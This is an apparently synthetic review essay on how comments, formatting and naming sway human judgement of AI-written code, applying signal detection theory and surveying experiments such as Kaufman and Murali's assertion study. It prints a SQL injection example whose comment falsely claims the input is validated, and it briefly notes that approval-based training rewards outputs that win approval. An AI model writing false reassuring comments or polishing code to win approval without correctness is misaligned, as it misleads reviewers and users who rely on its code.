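# Surface polish as a confound in how humans judge machine-generated code

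## What surface polish is and how it can distort a judgement of code

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it enters the shared codebase. The author submits the proposed edits as a pull request, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the change. Besides finding defects, review aims to improve the code, pass on knowledge and share ownership of the codebase, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The practice began with the formal inspections that Fagan described at IBM in 1976, an expensive procedure with six stages. Most teams now use a lighter process, which Bacchelli and Bird called informal, tool-based and regular in a 2013 definition that *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats. Many teams have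 since added checklists and rules about how many approvals a change needs.

AI models now write much of the code that goes through review. Their code is usually well laid out, sensibly named and fully commented whether or not it works, and the worry is that reviewers let more bad code through because of how it looks. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large software company in the summer of 2026. Of the few hundred who compared the present with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 40% said they now met subtly incorrect code more often and 26% said less often. These are impressions, not bug counts, and they don't show whether polish contributed. Many practitioners suspect it did, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) turns practitioners' complaint about "surface plausibility" into a hypothesis for others to test.

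### Polish, correctness and ground truth

Surface polish means the features of code that can change without affecting what the code does: formatting, names, comments, tidy structure and the accompanying explanation. Code is correct if it gives the result its specification requires on every input the specification allows. It is secure if nobody who controls part of the input can make it do something its owner forbids. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that write review comments, similarly divides the changes reviewers request into "evolutionary" changes, which make code easier to maintain, and "functional" changes, which alter its behaviour. The match is inexact because evolutionary changes can include redesigns that go well beyond surface polish.

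The following function looks up users by name in a database. Here is a plain version:

```python
def get(db, n):
    q = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + n + "'"
    return db.execute(q).fetchall()
```

And here is a polished version, which builds exactly the same query:

```python
def find_users_by_name(connection, username):
    """Return the id and email of every user with this name."""

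    # username has already been validated, so it is safe to use here.
    query = (
        "SELECT id, email "
        "FROM users "
        "WHERE name = '" + username + "'"
    )
    return connection.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Both versions return the right rows for the name `alice`, so a quick test passes. But both paste the name straight into the database command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and receives every user's email address. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The name O'Brien also breaks the function, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early. The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name to the database separately, so that the database never reads it as part of the command.

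If nothing elsewhere in the program checks the name, the comment in the polished version is false about the thing a security reviewer most needs to know. The better names and neat layout aren't statements about safety, and they carry no information about the flaw. A reviewer might approve the code because they believed the comment or because the function looked professional. An experiment that only swapped the plain version for the polished one would not show which of these had happened.

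Judging the approval to be a mistake requires the ground truth, the best available independent answer to whether the code is correct or secure. It usually comes from thorough tests, known flaws or experts who work without a time limit. Tests can miss flaws that their inputs don't trigger, so a suite that tries only `alice` would pass both functions above. Many experimenters therefore use a seeded flaw, a bug or vulnerability that they put in the code themselves so that they know the right verdict.

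Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, selected their flawed items from existing AI model output. They paired each of 26 short Python functions with two model-written assertions, which are one-line checks on a function's output. One assertion in each pair was correct, meaning that it would not raise an error for any permitted input and output. The other would wrongly raise an error in at least one permitted case. Three of the researchers independently reviewed every item before any participant saw it.

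### When polish is a merit

Leaving the false comment aside, there is nothing wrong with preferring the polished function. Unlike `n`, the name `username` shows a reader what goes into the query, which may even make the injection easier to spot. At Google, where nearly every change is reviewed, engineers care more about whether a change is understandable than whether the review catches bugs, because people will read the code many more times than they write it. Google asks for three approvals. Another engineer vouches that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone qualified in the language's "readability" standard confirms that it follows the agreed style. Consistency also helps reviewers from other teams, who can rely on familiar conventions and concentrate on whether the change works.

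A confound is a factor that affects a measurement alongside, or instead of, what the measurement is meant to capture. Whether polish is a confound depends on the question. Polish is part of the answer when a team asks which version of the code it would rather maintain. But if the team asks whether a function is safe, and its answer changes when only the layout and comments change, then polish is a confound, and the team is wrongly inferring correctness from it.

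Inferring sound logic from tidy code probably had some basis when people wrote the code. Programmers who took care over names and layout plausibly took care over logic too, so tidy code was weak evidence of a careful author. An AI model can produce tidy code with almost no extra computation, so readers can infer much less about the logic from its tidiness.

Everyday approvals don't separate the two questions. Even Google's first approval covers correctness and comprehension together, and in most reviews one person fills all three roles. We therefore can't tell from an approval what the reviewer believed about the change's correctness. Reviewers also seem to spend much of their attention on the surface. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird's finding that style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent dominate review comments. It also cites a Microsoft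 study by Czerwonka and others, which concluded that reviews there do not catch deep logic errors. The paper argues for replacing human inspection with AI agents, which is a reason to treat its emphasis with caution, but Bacchelli and Bird published in 2013, long before that argument began. If reviewers mostly object to surface faults, they will find little to object to in a polished change.

### Acceptance threshold and discrimination

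If reviewers approve flawed code more often when it is polished, their false acceptance rate rises. This rate is the share of flawed code that they judge correct or approve, and some papers call it the false positive rate. The rate alone is not enough to determine why they approved more flawed code.

Polish may have lowered the reviewers' acceptance threshold, which is how much evidence of correctness they demand before approving code. They would then approve more code, both correct and flawed. Polish may instead have worsened their discrimination, which is how well they tell correct code from flawed code, regardless of their general readiness to approve. For example, a false comment could draw their attention away from the line with the bug. Polish may also improve discrimination, if clear names and layout make bugs easier to see. These effects can occur together and partly cancel out.

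Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first used in the study of perception, keeps threshold and discrimination apart. It starts from the assumption that each function leaves the reviewer with an impression of how likely it is to be correct. Impressions vary, but correct code gives higher ones on average, so that correct and flawed code form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer approves whenever the impression exceeds the threshold. Let H be the share of correct code that reviewers approve and F the false acceptance rate. The standard measures, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are then:

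d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The value of d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell correct code from flawed code at all. The value of c is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the curves cross. A negative c means a lean towards approval and a positive c a lean towards rejection. (Researchers who treat the bug as the signal, and rejection as the "yes" answer, get the same d′ from the same verdicts but a c with the opposite sign.)

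All the rates in this table are invented, to show what each effect would look like:

| Invented case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Polished code, lower threshold | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.33 | −0.62 |
| Polished code, worse discrimination | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| Polished code, better discrimination | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.02 | −0.17 |

For the plain code, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and c is minus half the sum of the two z-values, or about −0.16. For the polished code with the lower threshold, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.48) is −0.050, so d′ is about 1.33 and c is about −0.62. Discrimination has hardly changed, but reviewers now accept 48 of every hundred flawed functions instead of 30. That difference would also matter in approval-based training, which rewards a model's outputs for winning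 the approval of people or of an automated stand-in.

Accuracy alone would be misleading in this case. With equal numbers of correct and flawed functions, reviewers get 75% of the plain ones right and 71% of the polished ones, and an observer could easily mistake the drop for a loss of skill. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a sharper hypothetical example, from a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims to recognise 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, but d′ is 2.0 for both, and they differ only in how readily they say yes.

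The distinction between a moved threshold and reduced sensitivity affects which remedy will work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved, so remedies aimed at declining sensitivity would fail there. If a team's reviewers had merely become too ready to approve polished code, the team might do well to require a passing security test before every approval. If false comments were hiding the bugs, it might do better to have reviewers read the code with the comments switched off.

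In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, 86 programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so F was about 0.51. Applied to the results pooled over all participants, the same formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.62 and a c of roughly −0.33, which means the programmers discriminated weakly and leaned towards acceptance. These two numbers alone don't measure the effect of polish, because they average over assertions with good comments, bad comments and no comments.

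The calculation needs verdicts on both correct and flawed code. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. A study that shows reviewers only flawed code has this problem. It measures only F, which could rise because of either a lower threshold or worse discrimination. d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers can check with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. When each participant sees only a few functions, some will approve all the correct ones or none of the flawed ones. The value of z is then infinite, and the researcher has to apply a correction.

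Even in a well-designed study, researchers cannot tell from H, F and d′ whether polish leads reviewers to demand less of code or makes every function look slightly more correct to them. Either effect raises H and F, leaves d′ unchanged, and has the same result for the codebase. The results could differ when people choose between two pieces of code side by side, because that task has no approval threshold to lower, but looking more correct would still favour the polished code.

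### Quick cues and careful reading

The usual explanation for why polish might have this effect comes from research on persuasion. In 1980 the psychologist Shelly Chaiken set out the heuristic-systematic model to describe how people respond to a persuasive message. In systematic processing, people make the effort to read and weigh the content. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", to a cue that is easy to see. People try to save effort, so they examine a message only until they feel sure enough, and how sure they need to be depends on what is at stake. Both kinds of processing can happen at once, and a quick first impression can influence the careful reading that follows.

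For a reviewer with a long queue of pull requests, the tidy layout and the comment about validation in the example above are cues of this sort. The reviewer feels sure enough to approve the code without tracing where `username` came from. If reviewers treat the cues as evidence of correctness, they approve both correct and incorrect code more often. If the cues make them stop reading early, they also get worse at telling the two apart. But readable code is also easier to read carefully, so a reviewer may get further before stopping. The model is consistent with any of these outcomes, so it is more useful as a vocabulary than as a prediction unless researchers also measure how much people read.

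Alarcon, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applied the model to code in two studies published in 2017. Professional programmers rated code as more trustworthy when it was more readable or came from a more reputable source, while the code's organisation had a less regular, nonlinear effect. The second study, which ran online, largely reproduced the results for trust but found no significant main effects on the time participants spent reviewing. That doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that polish makes people read less. Higher trust also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers miss more bugs.

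The most direct tests of these effects change the code's comments, formatting, naming or author label (what a reviewer is told about who or what wrote the code) while keeping its behaviour fixed. Pull request records, preference votes and studies of people judging flawed model output are closer to everyday practice, but polish usually varies along with many other factors in them.

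## Experiments that add, remove or alter comments

Comments are the easiest part of surface polish to experiment with, because a computer ignores them when it runs the code. Kaufman and Murali varied the comments on material that was sometimes wrong and asked programmers to judge it. Most other researchers used working code and measured how much of it people copied, how far they trusted it or how well they understood it. Experiments on working code can show that comments influence programmers, but they cannot measure how often programmers accept wrong code.

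### Correct and incorrect assertions

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, each question showed one of the Python functions, a plain-English description of what it should do, and one of its two assertions. Most questions also had a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately.

One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With its variables renamed, the incorrect assertion for this function is:

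```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Suppose `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`, but the right-hand side of the assertion evaluates to `[1, 1]` because it keeps both copies of the 1 in `a`, so the assertion raises an error on a correct answer. Only 10% of the participants who judged this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who judged the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

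That correct assertion checks that every returned element is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. The researchers prepared four kinds of comment for every assertion, correct or incorrect, and also showed each assertion with no comment. The examples in this table are paraphrases of the comments on that correct assertion. The times are estimated averages across all the functions.

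| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Example | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Describes the same check | Elements are in both lists; the result is sorted, with no repeats | 114.5 s |
| Under-specified | Leaves out part of the check | Elements are in both lists; the result is sorted | 111.8 s |
| Over-specified | Describes a stricter check than the real one | As the exact comment, but each element must also occur only once in each list | 109.6 s |
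| Incorrect | Leaves out part of the check and adds something else | The result contains everything the lists have in common | 105.3 s |
| None | | | 94.3 s |

The labels describe how well a comment matches its assertion, not whether the assertion is correct. An exact comment on an incorrect assertion accurately describes what the assertion checks, which should make the error easier to spot.

Of the 106 people who answered the survey, 86 passed its attention checks and met the other criteria. Two-thirds of them were professional developers. Each participant had ten assertions to judge, and about 720 judgements remained after the researchers discarded those that took less than 20 seconds.

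Participants were 74% accurate on correct assertions and 49% accurate on incorrect ones, a difference that comes from the assertions, not the comments. Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may lean towards accepting AI output, or that finding an error in a logical statement may be harder than confirming that it has none. The pattern reversed for a function that deals with matching parentheses, where 82% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one, though only about a dozen people judged each version. Average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether or not participants were right.

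The researchers preregistered a prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. Participants who saw a comment, even an exact one, showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over those who saw none. Every participant could read the function's own description, so this result concerns the effect of an extra comment, not of documentation as a whole.

The effect of comments also did not differ between correct and incorrect assertions, as it would have if comments had made people more willing to approve. However, the experiment was too small to rule out such a shift. The paper also does not report accuracy for each combination of comment type and correctness, so readers cannot calculate d′ and c for each kind of comment.

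### The under-specified comments

Participants were, however, less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Their odds of a right answer, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 0.58 times as high. Accuracy with under-specified comments was 54.3%, so this odds ratio implies roughly 67% with exact ones.

Participants were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment, at 4.25 against 3.99 (p = 0.005). The accuracy result has a different baseline, because it compares under-specified comments with exact ones. The two findings together therefore don't show that a vague comment makes people both more confident and less accurate.

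Accuracy was 62.7% with no comment, 8.4 points higher than with under-specified comments, but Kaufman and Murali present this difference only as an anecdotal observation. Each condition had about 144 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference, from about 3 points in favour of under-specified comments to 20 points in favour of no comment. The experiment is therefore consistent with under-specified comments reducing accuracy and with their having no effect.

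The researchers did not apply a global correction for multiple comparisons. They argue that their planned analysis of comments used only three statistical models, one each for accuracy, response time and confidence, and that each model estimates all its effects together. But five comment conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a standard Bonferroni correction for just two comparisons, though the confidence result is more robust.

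The abstract attributes the loss of accuracy to "low-quality explanations", which is broader than the result. An under-specified comment omits something but says nothing false about the assertion. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy for over-specified or incorrect comments, which do contain falsehoods. The published averages also suggest that these comments did not lower accuracy much overall. If all the conditions were equally large, accuracy across the exact, over-specified and incorrect comments would have averaged about 63%, almost the same as with no comment.

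### Time and reading strategy

Participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who rightly rejected one took 123. For correct assertions the times were nearly equal, at 103 seconds for right answers and 108 for wrong ones. The quick mistakes fit the idea that reviewers stop reading once they feel sure enough. However, the experiment did not assign reading times, and finding an error may itself have added time if participants stopped to confirm it.

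Participants took longer with every kind of comment than with none, and longest with the exact ones, so the comments themselves don't seem to have caused the haste. The researchers suggest that people spent the extra time comparing the comment with the assertion, though if they did, it helped them little.

In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while working through five of the functions, which produced 50 answers. In 31 of these, the programmer read the English text first and then looked for confirmation in the code. Reading in this order could let a comment shape what the reader expects to find, but the follow-up did not test this because all its assertions had exact comments rather than misleading ones.

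The programmers most often rejected an assertion after working through an input on which it failed, but they usually suspected a problem already. In 12 cases they relied at least partly on intuition, a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, and those cases produced 7 of their 11 wrong answers. There were only ten programmers, though, and they may have turned to intuition when the question was hard.

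Neither experience nor familiarity with Python predicted accuracy in the main experiment. The comments and assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and every function was short enough for an online survey. Kaufman and Murali expect longer code to make the problem worse. That is plausible, but comments might also be more useful when readers cannot take in every line at once.

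### Copying code that works

A programmer's choice to use code is closer to approval than a rating is. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured that choice from the code people submitted. They recruited JavaScript programmers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 173 of 251 responses after removing low-effort answers and those that appeared to involve outside help. Nearly half of the 173 were IT professionals, and about 30% were students in related fields.

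Each participant first spent up to ten minutes on one of five exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. They then saw a ChatGPT solution to the same exercise, with or without comments, and could copy all of it, use part of it or keep their own code. The researchers paid each participant £2.60 and promised a £1 bonus for high-quality work, but in the end gave everyone the bonus.

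Li and colleagues measured adoption as the similarity between the submitted code and the AI solution. They counted identical lines, ignoring comments, and used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of two programs and disregards names and comments. They calculated each measure twice, as a share of the participant's code and as a share of the AI's, and combined the four numbers into one score. Copying the comments alone would therefore not have raised anyone's score.

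People who saw the commented solution ended up with code more similar to it (β = 0.336, p = 0.027). Adjusting for age, gender and attitudes to AI barely changed the coefficient (0.354). If the combined score has a standard deviation of 1, as such scores normally do, comments increased adoption by about a third of a standard deviation. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.63, so the true effect could be trivial or fairly large. The paper gives the overall model's p-value as 0.46, probably a misprint for 0.046, which matches the accompanying F statistic. If so, comments and expertise together explain only about 5% of the variation in similarity.

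All the AI solutions were correct and passed every LeetCode test, so copying more of them was not a mistake, and it was probably sensible for a participant who wanted the bonus. The experiment shows that comments can change what programmers do with code, but because it included no flawed solutions, it can't show whether comments would also have led participants to copy more bugs.

The two versions of each solution may also have differed in more than their comments. The researchers produced them by asking ChatGPT either to add meaningful comments or to leave comments out, and an AI model can write somewhat different code in response to different requests. Deleting the comments from a single solution would have been a cleaner test.

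Li and colleagues expected comments to matter less to experts, who should need less help to understand code, but they found no such difference. They suggest that novices adopted commented code because they understood it better, and that experts adopted it because they took comments as a sign of quality. Comments are a cue in the sense of Chaiken's model only in the second explanation. The experiment did not measure understanding or perceived quality.

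If experts do read comments as a sign of quality, the sign is not always reliable. A study by Aman and others, cited in a later paper by Alarcon's group, found that code with longer documentation comments needed more repairs after release. This doesn't mean the comments caused the faults, because programmers may well write longer comments on difficult code.

The 2025 paper recommends that makers of AI coding tools include comments to increase adoption. A company could follow that advice without making its model's code any more correct. In the journal version, Li, Treude and Turel (2026) limit their claim to lightweight, function-level tasks. The preprint lists solutions with errors as a subject for future research.

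### Trust in code that works

Alarcon's earlier work on readability and reputation left open how much comments alone affect trust. *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style* (Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues, 2018) varied those three features of comments in working code. According to the group's later summary in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), changing only the comments lowered programmers' ratings of trustworthiness and their intention to reuse the code, and affected how long they spent reviewing it. The summary does not separate the effects of validity, placement and style, so it does not show whether a false comment lowers trust more than a badly placed one.

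The code had no errors, so the programmers who became less willing to reuse it because of poor comments were undervaluing good code. This is the opposite mistake from accepting bad code because its comments are good. If programmers mark down code with bad comments, AI-generated code may be rated higher simply because it avoids them. The experiment cannot show whether good comments would have made the same programmers less careful with broken code.

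The 2020 experiment found no effect of comments. Alarcon and colleagues showed 51 programmers five repairs to C programs, with the old and new code side by side. Half the participants saw code with comments in its headers and half saw it without. The researchers also told them that the repairs came either from a human programmer called Bill or from GenProg, an automated repair program, and participants trusted the repairs attributed to Bill more. Each repair really came from the kind of source stated, human or automated, and passed all its tests, so again no participant judged code with a known flaw.

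Participants rated each repair from 1 to 7 on trustworthiness and related qualities and said whether they would use it. They also rated their willingness to rely on the repairer before and after seeing the repairs. Comments had no significant effect on any of these answers.

This is weak evidence that comments don't matter, because the header comments were irrelevant to the decision. They described the program as a whole, not the repairs, and were the same before and after each repair, so participants had no reason to credit them to the repairer. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have read the comments, and suggest using eye tracking to check this in future studies.

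It was also small, with about 25 people on each side of the comparison. A simple comparison of two groups that size has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, roughly what Li and colleagues found for adoption.

The researchers also removed one of the five repairs from every analysis after seeing the results. All the participants who saw the human version of that repair without header comments said they would use it, but only about 35% of those who saw it with comments did. Alarcon and colleagues explain that the repair probably looked safe because it made only a minor change. That could explain why everyone accepted the version without comments, but not why so few accepted the version with them. With about a dozen people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, though it runs against the researchers' prediction that code with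 comments would do better.

### Readability, understanding and speed

Older experiments on comments mostly test whether people understand code, which is a step toward judging it. In 2016 Börstler and Paech compared comments of different quality with no comments. They measured comprehension with cloze tests, in which readers fill in missing parts of a text, and asked how readable the code seemed. They did not measure whether readers accepted bugs.

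Later researchers differ somewhat in how they describe the findings. Li and colleagues say that any comments, even poor ones, made code seem more readable. Kaufman and Murali attribute the improvement in perceived readability to comments that add information, such as the purpose of the code, and note that comprehension did not necessarily improve. If even poor comments make code seem more readable, then readers' sense that they have understood the code is a bad guide to whether they have.

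A 2018 experiment by Nielebock and others found a similar mismatch. *Commenting source code* (Wilson, 2021) reports that 277 programmers worked on small tasks with different types of comment, and 157 people answered a questionnaire. Participants took longer when the code had documentation comments, yet they rated the effect of comments more favourably than the results justified. A post on the blog Shape of Code, *performance impact of comments on tasks taking a few minutes* (2021), analyses what appears to be the same experiment and estimates the delay at 30 seconds on tasks that took 205 seconds on average, or about 15%. Comments about the implementation caused no such delay. The study measured task performance and did not test whether people approved flawed code.

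Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found benefits from comments. In an experiment by Takang and others, comments improved comprehension whatever naming convention the code followed. Nurvitadhi and others found that comments on individual Java methods helped readers but comments on whole classes did not. Kolodziej found that people understood commented code faster and more accurately. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, describe the question as still debated and study it with eye tracking. This method can show whether readers looked at a comment, which the ratings in Alarcon's 2020 experiment could not.

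### Which outcomes comments affect

The evidence that comments change people's impressions of code is stronger than the evidence that they change how accurately people judge it. Comments made code seem more readable in Börstler and Paech's experiment, and under-specified comments made Kaufman and Murali's participants more confident. Adoption also rose in the one experiment that measured it, although impressions may not have been the reason. Accuracy improved in some of the comprehension experiments but not in Kaufman and Murali's, the only one of these studies to measure acceptance of known errors.

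The mixed results on accuracy probably depend largely on what the comments added. A comment on an unfamiliar method can give readers information that would take them a while to work out. Kaufman and Murali's comments restated a single line of code that was already on the screen, next to a description of the function. The header comments in Alarcon's 2020 experiment were unrelated to the code. If this explanation is right, comments have no single general effect, and an average over useful, redundant and irrelevant comments would not mean much.

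Alarcon's two experiments also conflict less than they seem to, because the group made comments worse in 2018 and removed them in 2020. Programmers could distrust code with bad comments and still not care whether a file has a header.

None of this shows that comments make people accept more flawed code. The adoption result is about correct solutions, and to apply it to flawed code, one must assume that comments would also make programmers copy more of an incorrect solution. They might, particularly if programmers took the comments as a sign of quality. But if programmers copied more because the comments helped them understand the solution, comments on an incorrect solution might help them notice the error.

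### False and overconfident comments

AI models can write comments that are clear but wrong, such as the claim in the SQL injection example that `username` "has already been validated". Very little of this research deals with such comments. Alarcon's 2018 experiment varied the validity of comments, but it measured trust and used working code. Börstler and Paech included poor comments in a test of comprehension.

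Kaufman and Murali come closest to testing a comment like the one about `username`, which describes a check that may not exist. Their over-specified comments describe an assertion as stricter than it is. But these comments only described what an assertion does, and none assured the reader that the assertion was right or that the code was safe. None of these experiments compared a confidently worded comment with a cautious one, so they provide no evidence about tone.

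The lack of a reported effect for false comments is also only weak evidence that they have none. About half of the judgements in each comment condition concerned incorrect assertions, so each false acceptance rate is estimated from only around 72 judgements. With a sample that small, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a 15-percentage-point increase caused by false comments.

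## Experiments that vary formatting, naming and structure

Experiments on layout, names and structure come closer than those on comments to testing appearance alone, because indentation cannot be false the way the comment about `username` was. Most of them used working code and asked programmers how far they trusted it. In the main exception, students searched a program for bugs and found fewer when the layout was bad, contrary to the usual worry that polish hides bugs.

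### How researchers make working code look worse

*Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness* (Walter, Gamble and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that Alarcon's group later used in several experiments. Walter and colleagues compiled a list of readability faults and a list of organisation faults from Java style guides, a textbook and questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Readability faults affect how the code looks on the page, and organisation faults affect how its parts fit together.

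| Treatment | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Letter case | A variable name that starts with a capital |
| Readability | Braces | An opening brace on a line of its own |
| Readability | Indentation | Lines at the same level that start in different columns |
| Readability | Line length and spacing | Overlong lines, or too many blank ones |
| Organisation | Grouping of methods | Related methods far apart |
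| Organisation | Declarations | Several variables on one line |
| Organisation | Control flow | Needless nesting |
| Organisation | Exception handling | Poor handling of errors |
| Organisation | Statements that need a second look | An `if` statement compressed into one line |

Here is an invented Java method that follows the style guides:

```java
int countActive(List<User> users) {
    int activeUsers = 0;
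    for (User user : users) {
        if (user.isActive()) {
            activeUsers++;
        }
    }
    return activeUsers;
}
```

And here is the same method with several readability faults:

```java
int countActive(List<User> users)
{ int ActiveUsers = 0;
    for (User user : users)
  {
        if (user.isActive()) { ActiveUsers++;}
      }
  return ActiveUsers; }
```

Both versions return the same number for every list of users.

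Walter and colleagues graded each treatment as high, medium or low. Code graded high followed the style guides. Code graded medium had roughly three to seven faults, which the researchers applied consistently, as if the programmer had learned a bad habit. Code graded low had more than seven faults of at least two kinds, applied inconsistently, as if the programmer was careless or several people had edited the file. Five experts from two organisations independently checked the grades.

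The researchers used 18 Java classes, one for each combination of readability, organisation and source label ("reputable" or "unknown"). They removed all comments, and every class compiled and produced the intended output. Participants saw an image of each class under a short description of its purpose, rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and chose "Use" or "Don't Use".

The readability faults fit the definition of surface polish well, but some of the organisation faults don't. One class in the set used nested error handlers for control flow and deliberately ignored the errors they caught. The class worked, but a real error could easily go unnoticed, so a reviewer's objection to it would be about more than appearance.

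The evidence for both treatments is also weaker because participants never saw two versions of the same class. Degrading a class did not change its behavior, but each combination of treatments used a different class with a different purpose, so a difference between "high" and "low" readability could partly be a difference between the classes.

### Effects on trust and reuse

Alarcon's group had earlier identified reputation, performance and transparency as influences on trust in code. Transparency means whatever helps a programmer understand what the code does, which includes readability and organisation, so the group expected both to raise trust.

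Walter and colleagues piloted the method with 12 programmers. Ryan, Walter and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse*, then used the same treatments with 73 programmers from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The table shows the share of decisions to use the code. The pilot figures come from the published counts, and the later ones are the paper's estimates, adjusted for the other factors.

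| Treatment | Level | Pilot, 12 people | Ryan and colleagues, 73 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | High | 78% | 90% |
| Readability | Medium | 63% | 85% |
| Readability | Low | 58% | 84% |
| Organisation | High | 54% | 81% |
| Organisation | Medium | 72% | 88% |
| Organisation | Low | 72% | 89% |
| Source | Reputable | 74% | 90% |
| Source | Unknown | 58% | 83% |

Programmers were more willing to use readable code and less willing to use well-organised code. The trust ratings in the pilot followed the same pattern. The pilot's significance tests treated 216 ratings from 12 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ryan and colleagues used a method that allows for repeated answers from the same person and still found significant differences between high and low readability (p = 0.012) and between high and low organisation (p = 0.001).

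The readability effect is small. Even at the lowest readability level, programmers said they would use the code 84% of the time. They knew from the start that all of it compiled, and Ryan and colleagues also wonder whether some participants were paying attention.

Because every class worked, these percentages are values of H, the share of correct code that reviewers approve. F, the false acceptance rate, is unknown. Suppose higher readability only lowers the threshold for approval, and reviewers would accept half of flawed, low-readability classes. A shift large enough to raise H from 0.84 to 0.90 would then raise F from 0.50 to about 0.61. If higher readability also made flaws easier to see, F would rise by less, or fall.

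The organisation result is harder to explain. Walter and colleagues suggest that very orderly code may look like the work of an anxious novice. Ryan and colleagues cite Alarcon's 2017 studies, in which programmers were willing to spend longer on disorganised code if it came from a reputable source. The extra time may have helped them understand the code better and so trust it more, though the second study found no significant main effects on time.

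It could also be a quirk of the classes. Ryan and colleagues took their material from the 2017 studies, so they would have reproduced any such quirk. Their published counts suggest that the classes did differ. Two of the 18 classes had no faults. Of the 73 programmers, 66 would have used the one labeled "unknown", but only 56 would have used the one labeled "reputable". That gap of 14 percentage points is more than twice the readability effect and is in the opposite direction to the average effect of the labels.

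Programmers who scored higher on a personality questionnaire for the tendency to look for explanations were less willing to reuse the code. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these programmers noticed more style faults. If so, people who read code closely may still use its appearance as evidence, though the experiment did not record what each person noticed.

Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, tracked programmers' eyes as they looked at code. The programmers looked at degraded code more often and for longer. Wrong letter case and badly placed declarations drew the most attention. So polished code seems to take less effort to read.

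In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an online experiment with 34 participants, reviewers most often cited readability and correctness as reasons for accepting or rejecting a change. As with everyday approvals, it is unclear how much each verdict depended on correctness.

### Whether untidy code hides bugs

Albayrak and Davenport, in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010), tested whether style faults make functional defects harder to find. They put the same six functional defects into four versions of a Java program about 100 lines long. To three of the versions they also added naming faults, layout faults (misused spaces within and between lines) or both. After a short training session, 88 first-year students each inspected one version with a checklist.

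| Version | Naming faults | Layout faults | Students | Real bugs found, out of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 23 | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| Bad names | 10 | 0 | 22 | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| Bad layout | 0 | 10 | 19 | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Here, a false alarm is a report of a defect that doesn't exist, not the acceptance of flawed code. Albayrak and Davenport call it a false positive.

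Students whose version had layout faults found 0.56 fewer bugs on average (25% fewer) than students whose version had none (p = 0.042). Naming faults made no significant difference (p = 0.81). Students whose version had both kinds of fault found the fewest real bugs and raised the most false alarms. This suggests they were worse at telling real bugs from correct code, because a change only in how readily they reported bugs would have moved both numbers in the same direction.

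However, the evidence is not strong. The layout result depends on combining the four versions into two pairs, and by a rough calculation from the published averages, no single untidy version differs significantly from the clean one. False alarms did not rise steadily with untidiness, since students given the clean version raised more than students whose version had only one kind of fault. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers seated students by course section and some did not turn up.

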